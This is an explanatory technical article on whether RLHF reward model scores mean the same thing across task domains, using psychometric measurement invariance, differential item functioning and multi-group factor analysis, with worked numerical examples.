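# Do Reward Models Measure the Same Thing Across Different Tasks?

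## Reward models, constructs and measurement invariance

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, meant to express how good the response is. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training a language model to write responses that people prefer. The prompts come from many domains, including casual chat, programming, mathematics and requests that the model ought to refuse. One network scores all the responses, and the training procedure treats a 4 for a chat reply and a 4 for a code fix as the same amount of reward.

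Whether those two 4s also express the same amount of quality is an empirical question. Psychologists and educational testers face a similar question when they compare countries on a mathematics test or an attitude scale. Before they can compare Japan with the United States, for example, they have to know that a given score means the same thing in both countries. They call this property measurement invariance, and their methods for testing it also apply to reward models, with domains in place of countries.

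### From comparisons to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preference data, typically judgments of which of two responses to a prompt is better, and fit a reward model to those judgments. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

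The reward model is usually itself a language model with a small extra layer, which turns the network's internal representation of the last token into a single number. People never supply that number. They supply comparisons, so the fitting needs an assumption that links scores to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every response a positive strength p and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). With each strength written as the exponential of a score r, this becomes

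P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The log-odds of preferring A therefore equal the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of being preferred. If A leads by one point, the chance is 73%, and if it leads by two, 88%. To fit the network, developers minimise the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the data. The loss is 0.13 for a pair in which the chosen response leads by two points and 2.13 for one in which it trails by two.

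The formula depends only on differences between scores. As Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so no comparison is between a chat reply and a code fix. Preference data therefore cannot determine the level of one domain's scores relative to another's.

The Bradley–Terry formula also has no term for why a response won. Lambert describes developers who build pairs by choosing a correct solution over an incorrect one, and notes that the result is still a Bradley–Terry model. A developer who pools these pairs with ordinary chat comparisons gets one network and one scale, fitted to correctness on some prompts and to people's taste on others.

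### Constructs and indicators

In the social sciences, a construct is something that cannot be observed directly, such as intelligence or an attitude, and an indicator is observable evidence for it. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2022) uses attitudes toward immigration as its example. Respondents rate, from 1 to 7, how much they agree that a country should welcome immigrants, support them on arrival and encourage them to come. The attitude is the construct, the three ratings are its indicators, and each rating reflects the attitude with some error. For a reward model, the construct is response quality as people judge it, and the score is an indicator of it.

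One label can cover several constructs. In *Position*, a paper on whether RLHF annotations record real preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. When these annotators disagree, they are judging different things. The argument is about differences between people, but it applies equally to domains, since a single annotator may reward comfort in a reply to someone grieving and working code in a reply to a programmer, and record both as "helpful".

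Repeating a measurement does not reveal whether it measures the wrong construct. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give highly consistent answers about the wrong construct. A reward model is even more consistent, because it is a fixed function that gives the same prompt and response the same score on every run, whatever the score measures.

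Wu, Li and Zumbo (2007), in *Decoding the Meaning of Factorial Invariance*, distinguish latent variables from constructs. A latent variable is a mathematical quantity estimated from the indicators, while a construct is a theoretical idea that gets its meaning from its relations to other ideas. Statistical tests of invariance concern the latent variable, so they cannot establish which construct it represents. For example, a set of reward models that scored only length, by the same rule in every domain, would pass a test of invariance among themselves, with length as the latent variable. Showing that the latent variable is quality requires evidence from outside the scores, such as whether the code runs.

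### Meredith's definition

The standard definition of measurement invariance comes from William Meredith's presidential address to the Psychometric Society. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, writes X for the observed score or set of scores, W for the latent variable, and V for the variable that sorts people into groups. He calls X measurement invariant with respect to V if

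F(x | w, v) = F(x | w) for all values x, w and v,

where F is the distribution function, and he credits the definition to Mellenbergh's work of 1989. Put in terms of reward models: for responses of a given quality, the distribution of scores does not depend on the domain. The condition covers the whole distribution, so it fails if scores for code are right on average but scatter more widely than scores for chat. Meredith also proves an equivalent statement, that score and group are independent once the latent variable is held fixed.

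He expected V to stand for attributes such as race, sex or age, but wrote that its precise nature is "immaterial", and mathematically V can also stand for domains. However, his set-up assumes a parent population for which it is appropriate to measure W with X. For reward models, this means that a chat reply and a code fix must share some kind of quality, which a sceptic could reasonably deny. That objection would count more against current RLHF practice than against the test, since developers who optimise one score over a mixture of prompts already assume that this shared kind of quality exists.

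Invariance across broad groups does not guarantee invariance across narrower ones. Meredith gives the example of a test that works the same way for men and women but might not if each sex is split by age. Similarly, a reward model could work the same way for chat and code overall but differently for Python and SQL.

When invariance fails, either the test is flawed or the construct itself differs between the two groups, according to Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* against giving AI systems psychological tests built for humans. If a reward model's scores behave differently for code than for conversation, the model may have learned a poor scale for code. Or people may mean something different by good code than by good conversation, in which case recalibrating the scores would not fix the problem.

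### What each level of invariance allows

Meredith's condition is demanding, and researchers usually break it down with a linear model. For a single response in a given domain,

score = offset + slope × quality + error.

The offset is the expected score at zero quality, and the slope is how many points the score rises for each unit of quality. Factor analysts call the offset an intercept and the slope a loading. Each domain may have its own offset, slope and spread of errors.

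Configural invariance holds when the same indicators reflect the same construct in every domain, even if the offsets and slopes differ. Slope invariance, also called metric or weak invariance, also requires equal slopes. Offset invariance, usually called strong or scalar invariance, requires equal offsets as well. "Scalar" here does not refer to a reward being a single number.

An invented example shows what goes wrong at each level. A tenant asks how to end a lease early, and a programmer asks for help with a function that drops the last row of a file. The policy answers both well. Suppose careful judges rate both responses at quality 3, and each prompt also has a weaker response at quality 1. Chat scores follow the rule 1 + 1 × quality, and the errors are zero.

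| Rule for code scores | Chat reply, weaker reply | Code fix, weaker fix | Comparisons that remain sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 × quality (all levels hold) | 4, 2 | 4, 2 | Order, gaps and absolute scores |
| −1 + 1 × quality (offset differs) | 4, 2 | 2, 0 | Order within a domain, gaps across domains |
| 1 + 0.5 × quality (slope differs) | 4, 2 | 2.5, 1.5 | Order within a domain |
| 1 + 1 × polish (construct differs) | 4, 2 | 1, 4 | None that concerns the quality of code |

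When only the offset differs between domains, the good response still leads the weaker one by two points in both, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives it an 88% chance of winning in each. But the absolute scores are not comparable across domains. A developer who keeps only responses scoring above 3 for further training keeps the tenant's reply and discards an equally good code fix.

With a different slope, the better fix in code still ranks above the worse one, but its lead shrinks to one point and its predicted chance of winning to 73%, although the difference in quality is the same as in chat. A policy that improves its code by two units of quality receives half the reward it would receive for the same improvement in chat.

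In the last row, the score for code tracks polish (tidy headings and a confident explanation) rather than whether the fix works. The working fix came with no explanation (polish 0) and the broken one with a well-presented explanation (polish 3), so the broken fix scores higher. Adjusting the offset or slope will not correct the order.

These levels match those Leitgöb and colleagues set out for surveys. Configural invariance alone allows no comparison between groups. Equal slopes allow researchers to compare covariances and unstandardised regression coefficients, and equal offsets allow them to compare means. For reward models, a regression coefficient could be the number of points a policy gains from a fixed improvement in its answers. Ranking responses within a domain requires only a positive slope and errors that are small relative to the gap in quality. Pairwise accuracy, the share of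 response pairs in which the reward model scores the better response higher, depends only on this ranking, so it would be perfect in both domains in the rows with a different offset or a different slope.

A stricter level of invariance also requires the errors to have equal variance. Meredith motivates this requirement with hiring and admissions, where equally qualified people have different chances of selection if the test is noisier for one group. Developers make a similar selection when they sample many responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. Where the errors are larger, the response they keep more often has the highest score because an error raised it.

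Wu and colleagues hold that measurement invariance requires all of these equalities, and they cite a review by Vandenberg and Lance to show that researchers in applied psychology seldom check them all. Of the studies in that review, 99% tested the slopes, 49% tested the error variances and only 12% tested the offsets, which comparisons of absolute scores depend on.

### Differential item functioning and impact

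Educational testers often study the same property one test question, or item, at a time. *Child development with the D-score* gives the example of climbing stairs, where two equally able children may differ in their chance of success because only one of them grew up with stairs. It calls this differential item functioning (DIF), a difference between groups that remains after matching them on the ability the item should measure. Meredith's definition covers DIF because X can be a single item or a whole test.

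A difference in average scores alone does not establish DIF. In the Educational Testing Service report *DIF Detection and Description*, Dorans and Holland (1992) distinguish DIF from impact, a real difference between groups in the construct, and insist on the need to "compare the comparable".

Suppose a policy's chat replies average a score of 4 and its code fixes average 2, with chat scores following the rule 1 + 1 × quality as before. If code scores follow the same rule, the fixes have an average quality of 1, compared with 3 for the chat replies. The policy is then worse at code, and the score difference is entirely impact. But if the offset for code is −1, the fixes also have an average quality of 3, and the score difference is entirely DIF. Both cases produce the same average scores, so collecting more scores won't distinguish them. An investigator needs some way to match responses on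 quality. This is also true when the average scores are equal, because a low offset on one task can hide a real advantage in quality.

Impact, a real difference between groups in the latent variable, is not a defect in a measure. Meredith assumes throughout that the latent variable and the grouping variable are related, and Wu and colleagues do not require the latent variable to have the same mean or variance in every group for invariance to hold. A reward model may therefore score code lower than chat if the code is worse.

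DIF can be uniform or non-uniform. Under uniform DIF, one group scores lower at every level of the construct, and *Extending the PROMIS item bank*, a study of a health questionnaire, describes the curves relating the item to the construct as roughly parallel. Under non-uniform DIF, the difference between groups depends on the level, and the curves cross. In the linear model, according to *Measurement invariance of the kidney disease and quality of life instrument (KDQOL-SF)*, unequal offsets produce uniform DIF and unequal slopes produce non-uniform DIF.

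When the lines cross, a test at only one level of quality can miss DIF. Suppose code scores follow 2.5 + 0.5 × quality. The good fix, at quality 3, now scores 4, the same as the good chat reply, so a test that used only good responses would find no DIF. But the weaker fix, at quality 1, scores 3, while the weaker reply scores 2.

A reward model can show DIF even if it applies the same rule in every domain. Meredith argues that item bias probably depends on latent variables that are irrelevant to what the test's makers wanted to measure, and on which the groups differ. Length is an obvious candidate, and Lambert lists length bias among the known difficulties of RLHF. Suppose a reward model adds half a point per hundred words in every domain, and chat replies typically run to 300 words and code fixes to 100. A typical chat reply will then score one point higher than a typical code fix of equal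 quality.

### Domains as groups, responses as test-takers

In a school test, pupils belong to groups, answer questions and differ in ability. To study reward scores across domains, an investigator treats domains as the groups, responses as the pupils, and response quality as the ability. The questions are either several reward models that score the same responses, or separate criteria, such as correctness and clarity, each with its own score.

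| School test | Responses as test-takers | Reward models as test-takers |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of pupils | Domains | Families of reward models |
| Pupils | Responses | Reward models |
| Questions | Reward models or criteria | Benchmark comparisons |
| Ability | Response quality | Skill in ranking responses |

The analogy is weakest where it treats reward models as test questions. Meredith's factor model requires the parts of the indicators that the common factor does not explain to be uncorrelated. But reward models fitted to the same preference data may well share errors. If five of them all overrate long chat replies, the shared error will be mistaken for quality, and their agreement will be poor evidence that they measure quality.

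The right-hand column of the table concerns a different question. Sühr and colleagues note that research on fairness in machine learning treats models as measuring instruments and people as the subjects, whereas benchmarking treats models as the subjects. Reward models can be either. *RewardBench 2* (2025) treats them as subjects. It evaluates more than 100 reward models across many domains, and leading models on the original RewardBench score 20 or more points lower on it. Such results are evidence about which reward models rank responses well, and in which domains. An invariance study with reward models as subjects could then test whether the benchmark's questions work the same way for reward models built on different base models.

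Neither result would show whether a score of 4 in chat means the same as a 4 in code. A reward model could rank nine pairs in ten correctly in both domains even if all its code scores were three points too low, because adding three points to each of them would not change their order. Accuracy is not enough even for choosing a reward model for training. According to *RewardBench 2*, performance after RLHF can fall significantly when the reward model and the policy come from different base models.

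## What preference training fixes and what it leaves undetermined

Adding three points to every code score would leave the training loss unchanged, so training would not correct a network whose code scores are all three points too low. More preference data of the usual kind would not help. The loss does depend on the gap between two scores, but the gap that minimises it depends on both how much better one response is and how reliably people pick the better one.

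### Why the offset drops out

Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. Take any function c that assigns a number to each prompt, and build a shifted reward model:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x).

When people compare responses A and B to the same prompt x, the shifted model gives the difference

r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = [r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

The two c(x) terms cancel, so both models predict the same probability that A wins and have the same loss on this pair and on a dataset of any size. Lambert's observation about adding one constant to every score is the case in which c is the same for all prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general result as a proposition, in which each prompt can have its own constant. A domain offset is another special case, for example with c(x) = −3 for code prompts and 0 for chat prompts.

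*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, c(x). It proves that equivalent functions predict the same preferences, both for pairs and for rankings of several responses. In a ranking, the probability that a response comes first is its exponentiated score divided by the sum of all the exponentiated scores. Adding c(x) to every score multiplies the numerator and every term of the sum by e^c(x), which cancels. Asking annotators to rank ten responses to a prompt instead of two would therefore not help determine c(x).

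Equivalent functions also share the same optimal policy under the usual RLHF objective, so in theory the offset matters mainly where developers compare scores across prompts, for example to filter a dataset. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) studies this use and shows that, depending on the choice of c, the share of score variance that lies between prompts can take any value from 0 up to, but not including, 1, without changing the loss or the pairwise accuracy.

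### Where the offsets come from

A trained reward model still gives definite scores, so something other than the loss must set their levels. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model as many Bradley–Terry models, one for each prompt, joined by shared parameters in a single network. Each of these models has its own arbitrary zero. If every prompt had separate parameters, the zeros would stay where the initial values put them, but in a shared network, training on one prompt also changes the scores for others.

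The loss gradient for a single pair pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down by the same amount, so it puts no direct pressure on their average. In a simplified model, only the last layer learns, and the score is the dot product of a weight vector and the network's representation of the response. A training step on a chat pair then moves the weights in the direction of the chosen representation minus the rejected one. This changes a code response's score in proportion to its representation's component in that direction. If chosen chat replies tend to be more neatly formatted than rejected ones, and nearly all code responses are neatly formatted, training on chat will raise code scores overall. Comparisons between neatly formatted code responses will not counteract this increase.

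Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that levels that arise in this way still carry information. They took 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rate helpfulness from 0 to 4, with four responses to each prompt. They scored all the responses with six released reward models and kept each model's top 30%, regardless of prompt. The selected responses had mean helpfulness ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, depending on the model, compared with 2.83 for a random selection.

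The researchers then subtracted from each score the mean score of twelve other, separately generated responses to the same prompt. This removes each prompt's overall score level but preserves the ranking of responses within it. All six models now selected worse sets. The three trained on pairwise preferences lost 0.15 to 0.33 rating points, and the three trained on ratings lost 0.07 to 0.15. So pairwise training had produced useful levels even though its loss does not depend on them.

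Score levels can be useful and still be badly scaled. On a later dataset, HelpSteer2, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in the six models' scores, but about none of the variance in human ratings of the same responses. On HelpSteer, the share was 45% to 65% for eighteen scorers and 26% for the human ratings. Noise in the ratings explains part of the gap on HelpSteer, since correcting for it raises the human share to somewhere between 32% and 42%. The analysis does not group prompts by domain, so it doesn't show whether these models score code higher or lower than chat.

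Developers can also fix the offsets by convention. Rafailov and colleagues mention earlier work that normalised rewards to average zero for each prompt. This selects one function from each set of equivalent ones, but the average chat reply and the average code fix then both score zero, even if the policy is much worse at code. The convention would erase impact, the real difference in quality, along with any fault in the scale. To curb extreme scores, Hong and colleagues add a weaker constraint, a penalty that pulls the sum of the scores in each training batch toward zero. This penalty would not bring the two domains' scores closer together, because a batch with chat scores around 3 and an equal number of code scores around −3 already sums to about zero.

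Ratings, unlike comparisons, constrain the offset. When developers fit scores to ratings by squared error, the loss for a prompt splits into two parts. One depends on the differences between its responses, and the other is the squared gap between the mean score and the mean rating. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise matched models on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with the correct mean ratings, with the means shuffled among prompts, or with no term for the mean. On 1,123 held-out prompts, the larger model trained with correct means selected responses rated 0.118 points higher than those selected by the model with no mean term, and 0.111 points higher than those selected by the model with shuffled means. Yet the model with no mean term had the highest pairwise accuracy, at 76.1% compared with 75.3% for correct means, so a developer who chose by accuracy would have picked a model that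 selected lower-rated responses.

The problem of invariance remains with ratings, however, because annotators may apply different standards to different tasks. If they are stricter about code than about chat, a model that reproduces their ratings perfectly will score code lower than equally good chat responses by the same offset.

### Slopes measure agreement as well as quality

Slopes are different, because multiplying the scores in a domain changes the predictions. If one response leads another by a point, doubling both scores raises its predicted chance of winning from 73% to 88%, which increases the loss if people choose it only 73% of the time. Preference data therefore fix the size of a score gap, but in units of agreement, with one point equal to one unit of log-odds.

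Suppose that a pair of mathematical solutions and a pair of short stories have the same true gap in quality. In mathematics, 90% of judges pick the better response, and in creative writing 65% do. The best-fitting score gaps are then

mathematics: ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20

creative writing: ln(0.65 / 0.35) = 0.62.

The same improvement in quality adds about three and a half times as many points in mathematics as it does for stories. But the percentages alone do not show that the quality gaps are equal. They would fit just as well if judges were equally reliable in both domains and the stories were closer in quality.

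| | Mathematics | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Judges who pick the better response | 90% | 65% |
| Fitted score gap | 2.20 | 0.62 |
| Slope, if the quality gap is 1 in both domains | 2.20 | 0.62 |
| Quality gap, if the slope is 1 in both domains | 2.20 | 0.62 |

In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) show where the ambiguity comes from. They assume that each response has a true value, that each annotator perceives this value plus a personal bias, and that the annotator picks whichever response seems better. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution with spread b, the better response wins with probability σ(quality gap / b), where the quality gap is the difference between the true values. The usual formula omits b, so the fitted score gap is the quality gap divided by b, and the slope in the linear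 model of the previous section is 1 / b.

Later in the paper, Sun and colleagues describe an annotator's ability by a number β, which corresponds to 1 / b, and the variety of the responses by the standard deviation of their true values. They conclude that the two effects are "always coupled". If the true values are normally distributed, annotators label about 67.5% of pairs correctly when β times the standard deviation is 1, and about 77.8% when it is 2. The higher figure could come from annotators who are twice as discerning or from responses that are twice as varied.

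One could avoid the ambiguity by defining the construct as agreement among judges. A one-point gap would then mean the same odds of winning in every domain, and the slopes would be equal by definition. This is coherent, but it changes what a high score means, because a slight improvement that everyone notices would raise the score more than a large one that divides opinion. People who disagree about a story may also be judging different things, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue about the word "helpful". In that case, a small gap reflects a split among judges and is little evidence of how good either story is.

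When developers build mathematics pairs by checking solutions, the correct solution always wins. The fitted gap is 4.60 for 99% agreement and 6.91 for 99.9%, but it has no finite value for 100%, because widening the gap always lowers the loss. The gap between the scores of correct and incorrect solutions then depends on when training stops, on any penalty for large scores and on whether the network can tell the solutions apart.

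That last condition applies in every domain. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with public leaderboards for language models, on which people made more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. In preference data, a response typically appears in only one comparison, so the network has to estimate its chance of winning from similar pairs. If the network cannot detect the error in a flawed proof, it will predict a chance near 50% that a correct proof beats it, even if 90% of mathematicians would prefer the correct one. A small gap between fitted rewards can therefore reflect a small difference in quality, noisy judges or a network that cannot detect the differences the judges notice.

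### Comparing responses to different prompts

The offset cancels only because both responses answer the same prompt. If annotators compared response A to prompt x₁ with response B to prompt x₂, the shifted model's difference would be

r(x₁, A) − r(x₂, B) + c(x₁) − c(x₂),

and the data would bear on c(x₁) − c(x₂). Suppose the tenant's reply scores 4 and an equally good code fix scores 2. If judges who compare them directly split evenly, the Bradley–Terry formula requires equal scores, so the fix has to gain two points relative to the reply. Comparisons that link all the prompts, directly or through a chain of others, leave only a single constant for the whole scale.

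Sun and colleagues argue for comparing responses to different prompts. They see no theoretical reason to restrict annotators to one prompt at a time, since the Bradley–Terry model came from contests in which any player might meet any other. They also prove that, with enough data and a sufficiently smooth true reward, a network's scores approach the true ones up to an additive constant. The proof bounds the error in score differences for the kinds of pairs that annotators compare. If annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, the bound still allows a different constant for each prompt.

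Their main argument is that annotators should make fewer mistakes when comparing responses to different prompts, because those responses differ more in value on average. Two responses to one prompt from the same language model are often about equally good, which makes them hard to tell apart. Sun and colleagues prove this for cases where the values of responses to a prompt follow a symmetric distribution with a single peak, and where annotators' accuracy rises with the gap in value between two responses, but at a diminishing rate.

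They then tested the idea with six language models and two datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, using 40,000 labelled pairs in the main experiments. Reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs did better than those trained on same-prompt pairs. The advantage was large when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality and shrank when the researchers paired the best response with the worst.

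These results support the argument about label quality more than the use of cross-prompt comparison to align domains. An existing reward model supplied the labels in place of people. It scores every response, so it can always rank responses to different prompts, and a model trained on its labels will copy whatever offsets it has. The researchers also judged each new reward model by how well it picked the best of many responses to the same prompt, a choice that offsets cannot affect.

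The objection to using people to compare responses across tasks is that they may have no stable answer to "is this poem better than that proof?" Hong and colleagues take the Bradley–Terry model to apply to "directly comparable components", by which they mean responses to one fixed prompt. The question is also ambiguous, since an annotator could judge which response does more for the person who requested it or which comes closer to the best possible response to its own prompt. A competent limerick might be less useful than a routine proof but closer to the best possible response to its prompt. Each version of the question would produce a different offset, and developers would have to decide which one the reward should reflect.

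We can test whether people's answers fit a single scale. Suppose judges prefer typical chat replies to typical code fixes 62% of the time, and typical code fixes to typical proofs equally often. Each preference corresponds to a lead of about half a point, so chat should lead proofs by about one point and win 73% of those comparisons. If it wins only half of them, no set of offsets will fit all three results.

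Consistent answers would also reveal slopes. Suppose judges split evenly between the better solution and the better story from the earlier example, and also between the worse solution and the worse story. If errors are equally likely in both directions, the quality gap between the two solutions must equal the gap between the two stories, however noisy the judgments. Fitted gaps of 2.20 and 0.62 would then mean that the slopes differ. Same-prompt comparisons can't provide this evidence, but obtaining it depends on people being able to make the cross-domain judgments.

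### Why a test of DIF needs an anchor

Educational testers have the same problem. In the Rasch model, a standard model of test answers, the probability that a pupil answers a question correctly is σ(ability − difficulty). This is the Bradley–Terry model with the pupil and the question as the two competitors. Adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, so the answers determine only differences, such as how much harder one question is than another.

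With two groups of pupils, the constant can differ between groups. Bechger and Maris (2015), in *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning*, conclude that the model needs an arbitrary zero for each group, just as a reward model has one for each prompt. The usual approach is to set the difficulty of one reference question to zero in both groups. This makes the question an anchor, which is assumed to work the same way for everyone. The choice of reference question also determines which other questions appear to show DIF, as their three-question example illustrates.

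| Difficulty in group 1, group 2 | Question 1 as anchor | Question 2 as anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0, 0 | −0.5, 1 |
| Question 2 | 0.5, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Question 3 | 1, −0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Questions that appear to show DIF | 2 and 3 | 1 |

Both columns describe the same answers and fit them equally well. The data do establish that question 1 has moved relative to the other two.

The choice of anchor can have large consequences. An earlier report, *A Different View on DIF* (Bechger, Maris and Verstralen, 2010), applies the same pattern to an invented arithmetic test for pupils in the last year of primary school and the first year of secondary school. One could anchor the scale on questions 2 and 3, because they are the largest set that agrees, or on question 1, a plain subtraction, because curriculum experts expect both groups to find it easy. With a fixed pass mark, half of the second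 group passes under one anchor and about 10% under the other. A shift in the difficulty of every question looks exactly like a difference in ability, so the test results cannot show which figure is right.

The same instability appears in real data. Bechger and Maris applied three common DIF tests to six questions that 2,768 Dutch trainee teachers had answered. All three tests flagged the same four questions. When they removed two of these and reran the tests, the other two were no longer flagged, but a question that had previously passed was.

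Many testers choose an anchor by assuming that only a minority of questions show DIF, an assumption that Bechger and Maris say "cannot be proven correct or incorrect using empirical evidence". *Anchor Point Selection* (Strobl, Kopf and colleagues, 2021) aligns the groups using the Gini index, a measure of inequality from economics. *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) develops a method that does not require the investigator to name the anchors in advance. Such methods make the choice less arbitrary, but they still need some assumption in place of the anchor, because the model fits equally well wherever the zeros are placed.

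It is harder to test whether a single reward model measures the same thing across tasks than to test this for a school exam. Pupils in different groups answer the same exam questions, so we can check whether some questions work differently from the rest in one group. A reward model gives each response only one score, and a chat reply and a code fix answer different prompts, so the two domains share no items to compare. In the linear model, the scores in a domain provide only a mean and a variance, but there are five unknowns: the offset, the slope, the spread of the errors, and the mean and variance of quality. Scoring more responses makes the mean and variance more precise but does not add a third quantity.

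An investigator therefore needs more information to compare scores across domains. Several reward models, or separate scores for different criteria, provide more indicators, but at least one has to serve as an anchor across domains. Matched content, such as the same answer in two languages, holds quality constant as long as the translation preserves it. An outside criterion, such as whether code passes its tests, measures quality without using the scores, but to compare levels across domains, the investigator must then judge how good a chat reply has to be to match a passing program.

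## Factor models with task domains as groups

When several reward models score the same responses, investigators can test for invariance with multi-group confirmatory factor analysis, a method common in survey research that relies on how the scores rise and fall together. Each response is a case, each reward model is an indicator and each domain is a group. The investigator fits a linear model in each domain, then forces the slopes and offsets to be equal across domains and checks how much the fit worsens.

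Separate reward models are the obvious indicators, but a single model can supply several if it has multiple output layers (heads) that score attributes such as correctness and verbosity. A grader can also score each response against a list of written criteria (a rubric).

### What extra indicators provide

In domain g, the score that reward model j gives a response is

score = offset(j, g) + slope(j, g) × quality + error.

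The method assumes that the errors of different reward models are uncorrelated. The scores of reward models A and B then covary only because both depend on quality, and

cov(A, B) = slope of A × slope of B × variance of quality.

In each domain, a single reward model provides two quantities for five unknowns. Three reward models provide nine quantities (three means, three variances and three covariances) for eleven unknowns (three offsets, three slopes, three error variances, and the mean and variance of quality). Quality has no natural zero or unit, so the investigator sets its mean and variance by convention, which leaves nine unknowns for nine quantities.

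Researchers can test measurement invariance with a single indicator, but they learn less than with several. *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* (2026) presents a method that needs only the answers to one survey question and each respondent's group. The method cannot separate a difference in slope from a difference in spread, and the paper recommends against using it when several questions are available.

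### The nested steps

The investigator fits three versions of the model, each with more constraints than the last. The table gives each version's degrees of freedom for two domains, which is the number of observed means, variances and covariances minus the number of unknowns estimated. A version can fail to fit the data only if it has degrees of freedom.

| Version | Constraint | Spare quantities with 3 reward models | With 4 reward models |
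|---|---|---|---|
| Same structure | One quality factor in each domain | 0 | 4 |
| Equal slopes | Each reward model also has the same slope in both domains | 2 | 7 |
| Equal offsets | Each reward model also has the same offset in both domains | 4 | 10 |

With three reward models, a single factor can reproduce almost any set of scores exactly, so testing for the same structure takes at least four. A single factor then requires that

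cov(A, B) × cov(C, D) = cov(A, C) × cov(B, D),

because each side is the product of all four slopes and the squared variance of quality. If A and B both favour long code responses, cov(A, B) will be too large in code and the equality will fail there.

Equal slopes give quality the same unit in both domains, so the investigator can compare how much it varies in each. If the offsets are also equal, quality has the same zero in both domains, and the investigator can estimate impact, the difference in mean quality between the domains.

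Reward models trained on pairwise preferences are more likely to fail at the offsets than at the slopes, because their training loss does not determine the level of each prompt's scores. To test the slopes separately, an investigator can subtract each reward model's mean score for a prompt from its individual scores for that prompt. This removes every offset and leaves the covariances among responses to the same prompt. Responses to the same prompt are not independent, so the analysis has to account for clustering by prompt.

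### Judging the fit

A χ² statistic measures how far the means and covariances implied by the model are from the observed ones. A constraint is rejected if adding it raises χ² by more than chance would. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) applied this test to a survey about how threatening people find AI, with three areas of application as the groups. The constraint of equal slopes held, but requiring equal offsets made the fit significantly worse (χ² rose by 32.6 for 16 constraints, p = 0.008). Measurement was weakest for loan decisions.

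χ² grows with the number of cases even when the degree of misfit stays the same. Reward models can easily score a million responses, and in a sample that large, a slope difference too small to matter would be statistically significant. Researchers therefore also use the comparative fit index (CFI), which compares the model's excess misfit (χ² minus the degrees of freedom) with that of a baseline in which the indicators are unrelated. Suppose the excess is 10,000 for the baseline, 20 with free slopes and 150 with equal slopes. The CFI then falls from 1 − 20/10,000 = 0.998 with free slopes to 1 − 150/10,000 = 0.985 with equal slopes. By a common rule, a drop of more than 0.01 is evidence against invariance, so the investigator would reject equal slopes based on this drop of 0.013.

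The rule comes from work on questionnaires and may not suit a small panel of reward models. D'Urso, Roover and colleagues (2022) found that the performance of the CFI and the RMSEA, another common index, depended heavily on the number of indicators, especially when they tested items one at a time, and they advise caution with both. Three or four reward models would be very few indicators, so an investigator would do better to report the estimated slopes and offsets alongside any conclusion based on a cut-off.

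### An example with three reward models

Suppose three reward models, A, B and C, score chat replies and code fixes without error. A and B follow the same rule in both domains, but C follows a different rule for code.

| Reward model | Rule in chat | Rule in code | Quality 3: chat, code | Quality 1: chat, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 + 1 × quality | 0 + 1 × quality | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| B | 1 + 0.5 × quality | 1 + 0.5 × quality | 2.5, 2.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |
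| C | 0 + 0.8 × quality | 1 + 0.3 × quality | 2.4, 1.9 | 0.8, 1.3 |
| Average of the three | | | 2.63, 2.47 | 1.10, 1.27 |

C scores a good code fix half a point lower than an equally good chat reply, and a weak code fix half a point higher than an equally weak reply. At quality 2, it gives both 1.6. If quality averages 2 in both domains, each reward model has the same mean score in chat as in code, so a developer who compared only the means would miss the difference. But a two-unit improvement in quality raises C's score by 1.6 points in chat and 0.6 in code. Averaging the three reward models only narrows this gap, with the same improvement raising the average score by 1.53 points in chat and 1.20 in code.

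The investigator cannot observe quality but can recover C's slopes from the covariances. If quality has a variance of 1 in both domains, the covariances are:

| | Chat | Code |
|---|---|---|
| cov(A, B) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| cov(A, C) | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| cov(B, C) | 0.40 | 0.15 |

Dividing cov(B, C) by cov(A, B) gives C's slope relative to A's, which is 0.8 in chat and 0.3 in code. Dividing cov(B, C) by cov(A, C) gives B's slope relative to A's, which is 0.5 in both domains. If the only difference were that code fixes varied less in quality than chat replies, all three covariances would shrink by the same factor and both ratios would stay the same.

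The usual remedy is partial invariance, in which the investigator lets C's slope and offset vary by domain but keeps those of A and B the same across domains. *Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers* (2017), which tested a questionnaire across countries and income groups, states the convention that researchers can still compare a factor's means across groups if at least two of its indicators have equal offsets in every group. A and B meet this minimum, so the investigator can use them to compare the quality of chat replies and code fixes.

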